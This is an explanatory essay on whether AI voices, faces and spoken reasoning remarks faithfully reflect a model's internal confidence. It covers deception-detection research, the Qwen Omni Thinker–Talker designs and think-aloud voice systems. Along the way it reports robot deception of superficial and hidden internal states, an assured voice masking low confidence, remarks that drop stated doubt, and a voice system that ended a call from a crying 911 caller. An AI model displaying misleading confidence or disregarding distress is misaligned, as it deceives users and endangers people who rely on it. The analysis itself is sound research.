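# Whether an AI's Face, Voice and Video Reflect Its Internal State

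## What a face or voice can tell us, and what an AI's internal state is

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems now speak in expressive voices, and some appear on screen as a live face that nods, smiles and looks concerned. A system's display is everything a person sees or hears from it, including its words, tone of voice, face, gestures and video. Its internal state is what it computes and represents while producing the display, such as how confident it is in an answer or which conclusion it has reached. The term implies nothing about whether the system experiences anything. For example, we can say that a chess program represents that it is losing without deciding whether it feels anything.

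Software generates an AI's face and voice, and nothing in the way engineers build them guarantees that they match the AI's internal state. A company can choose a cheerful voice for its assistant much as it chooses a colour for its website. But listeners interpret that voice using habits they formed with other people, whose tone and feelings are produced by the same body. Those habits have some basis, though less than most people assume.

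### Why people trust a face

The idea that people's bodies can give them away is old, but its modern form comes from *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, by the psychologists Ekman and Friesen (1969). The paper distinguishes leakage, which reveals what a person is trying to hide, from deception clues, which reveal only that some deception is going on. For example, a job applicant leaks fear if it shows briefly on their face before their smile returns, while a smile that lasts slightly too long is a deception clue.

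Their account is based on how fast the face moves and how much practice people get in controlling it. An ordinary expression often lasts about half a second, and a "micro" expression is so short that an untrained viewer usually misses it. An expression can therefore start before the person notices and suppresses it. But people hear comments on their faces all their lives and almost none on their feet, so they control their faces best. This explains the remark that "the face is equipped to lie the most and leak the most". They expected the hands and feet to give more reliable information.

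According to the US National Academies, a scientific advisory body, detecting a lie from someone's face or voice requires two things. Lying must put the person in a different psychological state than telling the truth does, and that state must change what others see and hear. If either condition fails, the observer can't tell from face or voice whether the person is lying.

A face that reveals emotion has an obvious benefit for the viewer but a less obvious one for its owner, as the psychologist Reed observes in *The Face Of Emotion*. The economist Robert Frank has the best-known explanation of why such tell-tale signs exist. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he argued that although a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, a person known to blush benefits overall in dealings that need trust, because others can safely deal with him. Frank's book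 *Passions Within Reason* (1988) extends the argument to emotions in general.

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* illustrates the problem Frank wanted to solve with a puzzle from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper would free his victim if he could be sure that she would not turn him in. She promises silence, but he has no reason to believe her because she would lose nothing by breaking the promise. Schelling suggested that she confess a terrible crime of her own, to give the kidnapper a hold over her, but few victims have such a crime to confess. On Frank's view, an emotion such as guilt can also make a promise believable, because a person who would feel real guilt at breaking her word has a reason to keep it. For this to work, others must be able to see that she is that sort of person.

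Collins, in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarizes the argument that emotions serve as signals only because they are hard to fake. If anyone could copy the look of guilt or sympathy, cheats would copy it, observers would stop paying attention, and the look would become useless even to sincere people. The biologist Amotz Zahavi reasoned similarly, as an article from Elon University explains. A signal that demands little of its sender may be honest, but listeners do better to trust one that demands a lot.

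Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Smiling is a Costly Signal of Cooperation Opportunities*, Centorrino, Djemai and colleagues (2011) had people record short video clips for strangers, who then decided whether to send them money. Convincing smiles were hard to produce on demand, and smiles that viewers found more convincing led to more cooperation. People also smiled more convincingly when the stakes were higher. The researchers infer that a good smile takes effort. But the result also means that the size of the reward could change the smile, so a smile may be an unreliable guide to character.

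Ross and Dumouchel argue in *Emotions as strategic signals* that Frank's theory relies on "constrained maximization", the doctrine that a rational agent will pass up the gains from cheating a fellow cooperator, and that this doctrine fails as game theory. Other researchers deny that facial displays express inner states. They hold that a display serves the interests of the animal that makes it, and that the recipient uses it to guess what that animal will do next. Emotion Researcher's *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* traces this view to studies of animal signalling.

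None of these arguments applies to a synthetic voice. It has no muscles that can move involuntarily, and its maker can produce a warm tone as easily as a flat one. The voice can still carry information about the AI's internal state, but only through the way engineers connected the two.

### How often people get it right

Even humans read each other poorly, at least when judging whether someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged the truthfulness of 4,435 others. In a typical experiment, 41 judges assessed one statement from each of 16 strangers, and each statement lasted about 52 seconds. In most of the experiments, half the statements were lies. The judges worked in real time. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies that gave judges training, polygraph records or repeated viewings, and studies in which judge and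 speaker already knew each other.

Judges were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They recognised 61% of truths but only 48% of lies, because they tended to believe people. They were more accurate with audio alone (53.0%) than with silent video (50.5%), and reached 54.0% with both. They also did better with a written transcript than with silent video. When judges saw only the face, their ratings of truths and lies differed by only about a hundredth of a standard deviation. They did no better when they saw only the body, although Ekman and Friesen had predicted that they would.

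In studies with silent video, viewers judged speakers truthful 54% of the time when the speakers had no special reason to want to be believed, and 47% when they had one. Both percentages cover truths and lies together. Bond and DePaulo suspect that people who fear being disbelieved start to look like the popular picture of a liar, even when they are telling the truth. The two percentages come from different studies, so other differences between the studies could contribute to the gap. Experiments that varied the motive directly found motivated liars slightly easier to catch.

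The 54% figure does not refute the theory of leakage, because Ekman and Friesen expected ordinary viewers to miss the fast signs. The Paul Ekman Group still recommends watching for them, though its *Deception Detection* repeats Ekman's caution that a single micro expression is not conclusive proof of lying. Experience does not seem to help much. Bond and DePaulo found no advantage for experienced judges in a later analysis of individual judges, reported in Science News' *Lie defectives*. The best individual score, about 75%, was no higher than lucky guessing would have produced.

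Bond and DePaulo point out that the effect, though small as a percentage, is larger than most effects that social psychologists study. They also excluded judgments of emotion, so the 54% measures how well people spot lies, not how well they tell a frightened face from a calm one. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the even split of truths and lies in such experiments. Outside the laboratory, most statements may well be true. If nine in ten were, the same judges would score about 60%, simply because they are inclined to believe people.

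### Inside a neural network

With a machine, we can also look inside. Current chatbots and voice assistants run on neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Text or sound enters as numbers, successive layers transform them, and the last layer produces a score for each possible next piece of text or sound. The layers multiply the numbers by weights, which are set during training and normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. The numbers passing through the layers vary, so the internal state has to be found in them.

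Activations are the numbers inside a network while it processes an input. A single layer may hold several thousand at once. One can picture such a list as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, in the way that two numbers fix a point on a map. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in this space. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is active: this text is in French, this speaker is angry, this answer is doubtful. (An emotion vector is a direction of this kind for a concept such as "desperate" or "calm".)

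A probe is a simple measurement on activations that estimates whether a concept is active. To build one for confidence, a researcher might run a few thousand questions through a model, save the activations, mark which answers were correct, and search for the direction that best separates the right answers from the wrong ones. For a new question, the probe measures how far along that direction the activations lie. A good score means the information is in the activations and easy to extract, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanies correct answers, such as short questions.

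Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept, then observing the effect. If a researcher adds the "doubtful" direction while the model is answering and the answers begin to hedge, that direction can cause hedging. A probe alone cannot establish this. However, steering too strongly can push the activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce, and the model's behavior there may reveal little about how it normally works.

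An instruction such as "sound confident" also affects the network's activations. Anyone asking whether a display matches the model's internal state therefore has to specify which state they mean, such as the model's confidence in its advice or its representation of how it has to sound.

### When a display is faithful

A display is faithful to a named state if it changes when the state changes and nothing else changes it while the state stays fixed.

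A driver learns nothing from a fuel gauge whose needle is stuck at "full". If the needle follows the fuel level but also jumps whenever the radio comes on, the driver learns something but can't tell whether the fuel or the radio moved it. Steadiness alone doesn't make a display informative. An avatar's permanent smile, like the stuck needle, stays the same whatever the avatar's internal state.

Each condition has its own test in an AI system. Researchers can test whether the display follows the state by changing the state, with harder questions or by steering, and checking whether the voice or face changes too. They can test whether anything else affects the display by holding the state constant and varying the operator's instructions, the voice setting, the software that animates the face, and the random sampling many models use to choose among likely words. Both conditions apply to every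 case below, from voice models and avatars to robots and disclosure laws.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Few displays will be perfectly faithful, and human faces aren't either, as the motivated speakers in Bond and DePaulo's data suggest. A faithful display also doesn't make a system right, because a model that is confident but wrong would still be faithful to its confidence if it sounded confident.

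### What an assured tone is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new information, can be used to calculate how much a listener learns from a speaker's tone. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the evidence supports a piece of advice, and the speaker sounds assured 70% of the time when it does and 40% of the time when it doesn't. In 200 such cases, 100 of each kind, the speaker sounds assured 110 times, and the evidence supports the advice in 70 of those. An assured tone therefore raises the probability from 50% to 70/110, or about 64%. A hesitant tone lowers it to 30/90, or about 33%, so the tone is useful to the listener, though far from proof.

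Now suppose the operator instructs a voice to sound assured, and it does so 95% of the time whether or not the answer is well supported. The listener hears 190 assured answers, 95 of them well supported, so the probability that an assured answer is well supported stays at 50%. The occasional hesitation is also uninformative, because it occurs equally often in both cases. Tone is informative only if the two rates differ, so a voice that always sounded doubtful would be equally uninformative.

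A listener who doesn't know the voice was instructed, and so still applies the old rates, will raise their estimate from 50% to 64% on hearing it, without good reason.

In an intermediate case, perhaps a more realistic one, the operator switches the instruction on for a random half of all calls without telling anyone. The voice then sounds assured 82.5% of the time when the advice is well supported and 67.5% of the time when it is not, so an assured tone raises the probability that the advice is well supported from 50% to only 55%. The tone is as informative as before on calls without the instruction, but listeners can't tell which calls those are, so they have to discount it on every call.

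For comparison, in those of Bond and DePaulo's experiments where half the statements were true, judges who decided from a stranger's words and manner that a statement was true were right about 54% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

### Who is speaking, and three kinds of deception

Listeners tend to confuse three questions: who is speaking, whether the speaker is human, and whether the expression matches the speaker's state. Answering one does not answer the others. A bank's assistant may truthfully say that it is an AI and belongs to the bank, but the caller still doesn't know whether its calm tone is related to its confidence. An actor weeping on stage is human, and the programme gives her name, but she may be using technique alone and feel no grief. When a criminal speaks through a copy of someone else's voice, a human is speaking, but not the person the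 listener thinks it is.

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher Danaher defines robotic deception as a robot's use of a signal, such as speech or a humanlike glance, in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, usually because the signal is false or misleading. The violation must also serve an ulterior purpose, either the robot's or a third party's. Danaher then sorts cases by what the signal is about.

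External-state deception concerns the world outside the robot. Danaher's example is a medical robot that misleads patients about their health to tempt them into treatment they don't need. In superficial-state deception, the robot signals a capacity or internal state that it lacks, as when it appears to look at someone but cannot see. In hidden-state deception, the signal conceals a capacity or state that the robot does have, as when it averts its eyes while a concealed camera keeps recording. He stresses that either of the last two can occur without the other; the robot with the concealed camera, for example, may also have working eyes.

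The two kinds of deception can also occur together, as when a model is instructed to speak in an assured voice. If the model's confidence is low, the assured tone signals confidence it lacks and hides its doubt. The dispute over whether superficial-state deception is wrong, or is even deception, concerns the case of the affectionate robot. Danaher also advises asking whose motives the signals serve, which applies to any talking machine. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which one man woos a woman with another man's words.

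In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) focus on the person deceived and argue that a robot's appearance and behaviour can create false beliefs without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer leaves an assistant on its default cheerful voice, not meaning to mislead anybody, and a customer hears the cheerfulness as confidence. Danaher's definition of deception requires an ulterior end, which is hard to find here, but for Sharkey and Sharkey the customer's false belief can be enough. The developer's motive doesn't affect whether the voice meets the two conditions of faithfulness, because they concern only what makes the display change.

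## Voice assistants in which one network writes and another speaks

In some voice assistants, one neural network writes the reply as text and another turns the text into speech. Whether the voice can reflect the first network's internal state depends on what the first network passes to the second. The Chinese company Alibaba has published the designs of three such systems, the Qwen Omni models, and changed the connection between the two networks from one version to the next.

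### From a question to a voice

In Qwen2.5-Omni, a network called the Thinker writes the text and another called the Talker speaks it. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) compares the Thinker to a brain and the Talker to a mouth. The Thinker is a large language model, which builds text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is also much larger than the Talker. In the second version, Qwen3-Omni, the Thinker has 30 billion weights and the Talker 3 billion, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025).

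When a caller asks Qwen3-Omni how often to take some tablets, software first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. A separate network, the audio encoder, then condenses the chart into one list of numbers for every 80 milliseconds of sound. The engineers trained the encoder on 20 million hours of audio, mostly for speech recognition, but its output can carry the caller's tone as well as the words.

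The Thinker processes these lists and scores every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to the scores, adds it to the reply and repeats the process. It passes tokens to the Talker as it picks them, so the caller can hear the start of a sentence before the Thinker has finished it.

The Talker produces audio codec tokens, which are entries in a learned catalogue of short sounds. For each 80 milliseconds of speech, it picks one entry for a rough version of the sound, and a small extra module adds detail with further entries. A final network converts the entries into a waveform, the signal that drives a loudspeaker. The codec tokens determine the pitch, pace, loudness and pauses that make up a tone of voice. The engineers calculate that the first sound can come out after about a quarter of a second.

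Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mini-Omni-Reasoner*, write a pipeline of this kind compactly:

h = Encoder(x),  t = Thinker(h),  zⱼ = Talker(tⱼ)

Here x is the caller's recording, h is the encoder's output, t is the sequence of text tokens in the reply, and zⱼ stands for the codec tokens that voice the j-th text token. In this simplified version the Talker receives only the text, so two internal states that lead to the same text also lead to the same range of possible voices. Real systems differ in what else they pass to the Talker.

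### What the Talker receives

In Qwen2.5-Omni (March 2025), the Talker received the text tokens together with the Thinker's activations. The engineers included the activations because they carry hints about what is coming, which help the Talker anticipate the content's "tone and attitude" when it starts speaking before the sentence is complete. They included the tokens because activations group words by meaning rather than sound. "Doctor" and "physician" may have almost the same activations, so the Talker needs the token to determine which word to pronounce.

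The Thinker's uncertainty could have affected the voice through this link, but the link alone doesn't show that it did. The engineers trained the Talker in three stages, first to continue speech in context, then to produce it stably, and finally to make voices more natural and controllable. None of these stages was meant to match the voice to the Thinker's confidence.

What the activations can carry also depends on which layer they come from. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (Gong, 2026) describes a very small open model of the same kind, with about 0.1 billion active weights, whose Talker reads a middle layer of the Thinker. The earliest layers haven't gathered enough context to settle, for example, whether a certain Chinese character should sound like "de" or "di". The last layer is too closely tied to the choice of the next text token. Gong picked the middle layer so that the speech would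 match the text, and confidence may or may not be easy to read from it.

In Qwen3-Omni (September 2025), the Talker no longer receives the writing network's activations for text. It works from the text tokens, the conversation so far, and features of any audio or images. The engineers kept those features partly for speech translation, where the translated sentence should preserve the original speaker's rhythm and quality of voice. They considered the activations unnecessary for the wording because, in their view, text tokens and embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for the tokens) are "effectively information-equivalent".

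The word tokens seem to give the Talker what it needs to pronounce a sentence, but they leave out the Thinker's scores. The Talker receives the same token for "eight" whether the Thinker scored that word at 99% or at 55% with "six" close behind. The activations behind the choice may also contain information about how close the scores were, but the Talker no longer receives them.

The engineers also removed the activations so that other software could intervene between the two parts. A developer can add a safety filter or a document search that edits the Thinker's text before it reaches the Talker. If a filter replaces a dose with "please check with your pharmacist", the Talker speaks the new sentence. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker would still have received activations from the deleted sentence, and might have spoken the replacement in a tone that suited the original. But the filter also makes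 it harder to learn about the Thinker from the outside, because the caller may hear words that the Thinker never produced.

Cutting the link also allowed the Thinker and the Talker to have separate system prompts, the standing instructions an operator sets before a conversation begins. One controls how the Thinker phrases its replies and the other how the Talker sounds.

Qwen3.5-Omni (April 2026) took this further by giving its Talker a dedicated prompt for voice characteristics (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026). The prompt can contain a written description or a sample of someone's speech for the Talker to copy. Users can also change the volume, speed and emotion by asking aloud.

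The Talker still adapts to the conversation. Its engineers trained it on more than 20 million hours of speech paired with context, so that it could adjust rhythm, loudness and emotion as a dialogue develops. They then trained it further on people's preferences between outputs. People comparing two recordings can judge which sounds more natural or better suits the words, but not which better matches the Thinker's confidence, unless someone shows them that confidence, so this kind of training has no obvious way to reward a voice that reflects it accurately.

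### One dose in two voices

In an invented example, the Thinker in Qwen3.5-Omni writes "Take one tablet every eight hours." Just before the number, it gave "eight" a probability of 55% and "six" 40%, so the caller nearly got different advice. An engineer saves the sentence and has the Talker speak it twice, first with a prompt for a cheerful voice and then with a prompt for a worried one.

The two recordings differ in pitch and pace, and in the codec tokens that encode them. The sentence is the same in both, and so are the Thinker's activations and its 55% score, because they came before the Talker's prompt had any effect. A caller who heard the cheerful version would probably feel surer of the dose than one who heard the worried version, though neither would have better grounds for confidence.

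The design fails the second condition of faithfulness because a prompt can change the display while the state stays fixed. The same is true of Gong's small model when the speaker changes. A new voice requires only a new sample and a set of numbers describing the speaker, with the Thinker's prompt and the Talker's weights unchanged.

To test the first condition, the engineer keeps the cheerful prompt and changes the internal state. Suppose the caller typed the question, and steering raises the score for "eight" from 55% to 99% without changing the words of the reply. In Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3.5-Omni, the Talker receives the same input as before, so any change in the voice comes from random sampling and not from the Thinker's confidence. If the caller had spoken the question, that confidence could still affect the voice, but only through the audio features, which pass through the Thinker on their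 way to the Talker. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker also receives the Thinker's activations, which would differ, so the voice might differ too.

A tone that depends only on the words can still be of some use. If the Thinker produces "I think it's eight hours, but check the label", a Talker that has learned from human speech will probably deliver the line with some hesitation. The tone then reflects the Thinker's confidence only through the words, so a caller could have learned as much from a transcript. It is also only as accurate as the written hedge. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) examines such hedges, and its results indicate that the doubt in most models' default wording poorly matches how often their answers are wrong.

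The spoken words sometimes differ from the Thinker's text. Gong compared the two for the small model and found an average character error rate of about 9%. The rate rose to about 28% when Gong trained a version with a Talker half as wide. This model is tiny, and far larger systems should do better. But the errors come from the Talker, and a caller who heard the wrong number of hours could not tell that the Thinker had produced the right one.

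Separate prompts have one advantage for an investigator. An operator who wants a reassuring voice has to ask for it somewhere, and in Qwen3.5-Omni that request can be in text that an auditor could read.

### Cascades and single networks

The older design is a cascade of three programs, and Gong says engineers still usually choose it. Speech recognition turns the caller's voice into text, a language model writes an answer, and text-to-speech software reads it aloud. The language model receives and produces only text, so if a caller sobs "I'm fine", it receives the words but not the sobbing.

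A cascade is easy to inspect because its parts pass only text to each other. For the same reason, the voice can't carry any information about the language model's state that the text lacks, unless a developer adds a separate signal. Qwen3-Omni's handling of tone is therefore in some ways closer to a cascade's than to Qwen2.5-Omni's, even though its engineers trained the parts to work as one system.

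A newer system can also behave like a cascade, whatever its design. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* describes tests of live voice systems on callers whose words and delivery disagreed. The systems acted on the words. In one test, a caller to the emergency number 911 was crying but insisted that everything was fine, and OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 ended the call. Yet when asked directly, the systems could mostly recognise that a speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Telling them to pay attention to delivery helped only partially and inconsistently.

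The 911 test concerns how a system responds to the caller's tone, rather than the tone it produces. But the systems mostly acted as though the caller's distress were absent, even though they could report it when asked. Information inside a network therefore doesn't necessarily affect its output, and a model could similarly have doubts that its voice doesn't reflect.

In a third design, a single network takes in sound and produces speech tokens itself, so it doesn't have to write text before speaking. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was an early and prominent example. OpenAI's system card for the model, a report on its safety testing, describes rare cases in which GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

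GPT-4o probably imitated the user's voice because the user's speech is part of the input from which the network predicts what comes next. Qwen3.5-Omni and Gong's model clone voices in a similar way, using a sample placed where the Talker will continue in the same voice, but nobody had asked GPT-4o to do this. The presence of the user's speech in the input is enough to explain the sudden change, which a listener might take as mockery or a sign of a hidden personality.

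Removing the text in the middle lets much more information about the internal state reach the voice. Whether the voice expresses the network's confidence depends on what the network learned, and it learned to predict speech from recordings of people. In those recordings, a hesitant tone goes with the speaker's doubt, not the network's. If the network trained on pharmacists who state doses briskly, the most likely continuation of a question about a dose is a brisk answer, even when the network's scores are split between dosing intervals of six and eight hours.

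Some recordings are also performances. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) points out that acted collections of emotional speech keep the wording neutral and convey the emotion through sound alone. An actor can read a neutral sentence angrily without being angry, so a network that learns from such recordings learns how people perform an emotion. The paper uses voice cloning to put the tone of one recording onto a sentence with a different meaning, such as a complaint in a happy voice or good news in a sad one.

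*Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) used a similar method with three text-to-speech systems, and listeners checked that the intended emotion came through. Both groups wanted test material for models that recognise emotion. Their method also shows that a synthetic voice can say almost any words in almost any tone.

*Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) separates uncertainty, a state of the speaker, from disfluencies such as "um", which are countable events. In people the two often occur together. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) counts the fillers and measures the pauses that a speech model inserted while reading text aloud. The model inserted "um" because people say it in such places,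 and since it already had the words, the "um" couldn't reflect a search for them.

Hesitation in the voice could still correlate somewhat with the writing network's confidence by accident. People hesitate over obscure facts, and models tend to have lower confidence about them too, so a speaking network that copies human hesitation might sound hesitant in roughly the right places. Only measurement can show how often this happens.

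### Does tone follow confidence?

A voice assistant can sound fluent while getting most answers wrong. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) reports that GPT-realtime, then a leading voice assistant, answered 6.1% of a set of mathematical problems correctly, while GPT-5, a text model from the same company, answered 74.8%. These figures are a year old, and because the two models differ, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of speaking. But a caller who trusted the voice assistant as much as the text model would have been badly misled, unless something in the voice revealed the errors.

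No published experiment appears to have compared a voice model's measured confidence with its tone on the same answers. Researchers have already developed most of what such an experiment needs, including ways to study the internal state. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied text models that state how confident they are. They steered activations, swapped them between runs and blocked the flow of information between positions in the text. They found that the models automatically evaluate their answers, store the result just after the answer, and retrieve it when a prompt asks for a confidence rating. The stored signal also contained more than the scores of the individual tokens.

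The signal that Kumaran and colleagues found forms once the answer is complete. If voice models work in the same way, a streaming voice will have started speaking the answer before the signal forms. The signal could affect the tone of whatever follows the answer, but the tone of the opening words would have to draw on some earlier estimate.

*Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) studies uncertainty in models that process audio. It includes a preliminary test, on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, that compares the model's confidence before it answers with its expected correctness, the probability that a randomly sampled answer to the question is right. Researchers can estimate expected correctness by asking the same question many times. If 14 of 20 sampled answers are right, the expected correctness is about 70%.

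The acoustic cues to confidence are better understood. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) reviews studies in which confident speakers talked faster and louder, paused less often and more briefly, and more often ended with falling pitch, while uncertain speakers more often ended with rising pitch. The findings on overall pitch conflict. Listeners rely on much the same cues to judge confidence, and the cues have the same effects in synthetic speech. In some of these studies, though, people were told to speak confidently or doubtfully, so part of the evidence describes how people perform confidence.

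*Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) describes an experiment by Kirkland and colleagues in which synthetic speech sounded most confident without fillers and least confident with a filler in the middle of the utterance.

Human speech is not a very demanding standard of comparison. Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, found that how certain speakers felt often differed from how certain they sounded to others. Their software classified a speaker's level of certainty better when it examined the phrase that caused the doubt as well as the whole utterance, and it could also predict which phrase that was. By this standard, a faithful voice reading out the tablet instructions would sound unsure at "eight" and confident about the rest.

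An experimenter could test whether Qwen2.5-Omni's voice reflects its confidence by estimating the expected correctness for, say, a thousand questions, having the model phrase every answer the same way, and measuring the pace, pitch and pauses. A correlation between expected correctness and these measurements would be weak evidence on its own, because obscure names take longer to pronounce and human speakers stumble over them too. Steering the Thinker's confidence while holding the text fixed would better test whether confidence itself changes the voice. Running the same questions through Qwen3-Omni as typed text would provide a control. Its Talker doesn't receive the Thinker's activations for text, so any remaining correlation would have to come from the wording and the conversation.

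## A voice that thinks aloud, and written reasoning

The voice assistants described so far can start speaking as soon as the Thinker picks its first words. A model that reasons first must finish its chain of thought, the working text that comes before an answer, before it can start speaking. On a set of spoken maths problems, one such model was silent for nearly 13 seconds before it answered.

*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, describes a system that makes short remarks while the user waits for it to reason. Given a test question about how many fish had vanished from a pond, the system began, "Okay, I need to figure out how many fish disappeared". The network that does the reasoning didn't compose this remark, though it sounds like a person starting on the problem.

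### Two networks, one voice

The reasoning network, or reasoner, began as the 7-billion-weight Thinker of Qwen2.5-Omni. A separate network of 0.5 billion weights, the think-aloud module, generates the remarks. One speech generator produces the audio for both the remarks and the final answer. The team trained it on speech in a single synthetic voice, so a caller can't easily hear when one network takes over from the other.

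The change of network also matters for tone. Like the Talker in Qwen2.5-Omni, the speech generator receives activations as well as text. Those activations come from the small module during the remarks and from the reasoner during the answer. A hesitant-sounding remark would therefore reflect uncertainty in the reasoner only if the small module had detected that uncertainty and conveyed it to the speech generator.

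The first remark depends on the question alone. When the caller stops talking, the reasoner emits a trigger token before it generates any reasoning, and the module composes a remark from the reasoner's activations for the question. If H_user stands for those activations and φ for a layer that converts them to the module's format, the module's input is

X₁ = φ(H_user)

At this point the reasoner has generated no working text, so the remark can restate the task but has no progress to report.

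Later remarks can draw on the reasoning itself. The reasoner emits more triggers as it goes, usually where it has completed a partial conclusion. For the k-th remark the input is

Xₖ = [Xₖ₋₁; Yₖ₋₁; φ(Hₖ₋₁)]

Here Yₖ₋₁ stands for the wording of the previous remark, and Hₖ₋₁ stands for the reasoner's activations for the text it generated between the two triggers. The semicolons mean that the software joins the pieces end to end. The module therefore receives the question, all the earlier remarks and the reasoner's activations up to the latest trigger. The reasoner keeps working while the caller listens, so at 40 tokens a second, the speed in the main tests, a four-second remark is at least 160 tokens out of date by the time it ends.

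Before the reasoner generates the final answer, the software appends the completed remarks to the reasoning text, so that the answer follows on from what the caller has already heard. Without this step, the voice might announce one approach and then present another. But because the remarks influence the answer, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the remarks followed the reasoning.

### How the module learned what to say

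The training data also encourages this. The team used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to generate reasoning text for an in-house collection of dialogues, and kept the text only if it supported the known answer. DeepSeek-R1 then picked out the paragraphs that ended in a partial conclusion and wrote a remark of at most ten words for each. The team prompted it for something like "a partially formed spoken thought", using only information from the reasoning up to that point. But the prompt also included the final answer and an instruction not to contradict that answer. DeepSeek-R1 then reworded the final answer to follow smoothly from the remarks.

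So the training remarks were written with the outcome of each problem already known, whereas a person thinking aloud doesn't know the outcome and will sometimes say things that turn out to be wrong. If the prompt worked as intended, the module was never trained on a remark that the answer later contradicted, even where the reasoning had made a mistake and corrected it. This should make for smooth conversation, but also for remarks that understate how much the reasoning changed course.

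It may also be hard to stop a language model from using an answer it has been shown. *Thinking While Speaking* (Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable system called ConvFill, in which a small network talks to the user while a large one reasons. When the researchers had language models generate training dialogues, even leading models often included hints of later reasoning in earlier remarks. The researchers regenerated each dialogue until it passed four automatic checks. Ao and colleagues describe no such check on their remarks.

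### Less silence, nearly the same accuracy

The table gives the results on the spoken maths problems, with the reasoner running at 40 tokens a second. "Extra wait" is how long the remarks continued after the final answer was ready to begin.

| Version | Accuracy, one-step problems | Accuracy, multi-step problems | Silence | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, no reasoning | 86.0% | 63.0% | not reported | not reported |
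| Reasons in silence, then speaks | 91.3% | 85.6% | 12.82 s | none |
| Thinks aloud, no scheduling | 90.7% | 84.5% | 1.03 s | 19.92 s |
| Thinks aloud, with scheduling | 91.6% | 83.6% | 0.36 s | 4.34 s |

Averaged over both kinds of problem, the full system scored 87.6%, compared with 88.5% for the silent reasoner and 74.5% for the version that didn't reason, so it kept most of the benefit of reasoning. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, the full system and the silent reasoner scored within half a point of each other.

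The last two rows differ because of scheduling. If a remark ends while the reasoner is still working, the software starts another one, based on the latest suitable passage of reasoning. If the reasoning ends first, the software cancels any remarks that it hasn't begun to synthesise and lets the current one finish. The remaining 4.34 seconds come from this last remark, when the caller is still hearing about the progress of reasoning that has already ended.

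The team also asked people to compare the system with one that stayed silent while reasoning, using 50 multi-step problems with three judges each. The judges preferred the talking system 85.3% of the time and found it more responsive 99.3% of the time. But a silent system is a weak baseline, and Ao and colleagues leave a controlled comparison with stock phrases such as "Let me think" to future work, so we can't tell from these ratings whether the content of the remarks mattered.

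They also didn't measure whether the remarks match the reasoning. They report an impression that the remarks were generally consistent with the final answers, but the feedback step would tend to produce that anyway. Srinivas and colleagues defined measures that come closer to testing this, including the share of filler phrases that don't contradict the large network's output and the share of later phrases that follow logically from that output. A stricter experiment would keep the question fixed, swap in activations from a run that reached a different partial result, and check whether the next remark changed to match.

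### A progress signal, or a glimpse of thought?

Ao and colleagues present the remarks as progress signals and say they don't intend them to expose the full chain of thought. A remark may restate the task, mention a milestone or lead into the next step. The term "thinking aloud" comes from psychology, where researchers ask people to voice their thoughts while they solve a problem and treat the recordings as data. The team uses the term for a different purpose. The remarks work well as progress signals. A caller who hears "I need to figure out how many fish disappeared" learns that the line is live and that the system has understood the question, which is useful on a bad connection.

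But listeners will probably infer more than that, because a person who says "Okay, I need to figure out..." usually is figuring something out. In the fish example, the reasoner finished while the first remark was still playing, and the software cancelled the other two. The caller therefore heard only one remark before the answer, and it was based only on the question.

The number of remarks is also part of the display. On any one machine, many remarks suggest long reasoning. But a slower machine would produce more remarks for the same reasoning, and a listener might take them as a sign of greater care.

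Later remarks can be more revealing. Ao and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about a rower, Julia, whose leaking boat is 64 seconds from shore. The reasoner treats the 64 as a distance in feet and the voice mentions this, which lets the user point out the mistake. The exchange is simulated because the system can't handle interruptions, but it shows how a remark could expose an error the user would otherwise have missed. A remark can also misstate confidence. In the reasoning text, the figure is "probably a typo", but the voice omits this doubt and says, "I've realized the distance to the shore is actually 64 feet".

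It is unclear whether such remarks lead people to trust a system too much. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which spoken fillers improved ratings of response time when the delay was 4 or 6.5 seconds, but didn't significantly improve ratings of competence or of the general impression the agent made. This is some evidence against the worry, at least for ordinary conversational fillers. A remark that mentions the caller's problem and seems to report a discovery might have a stronger effect.

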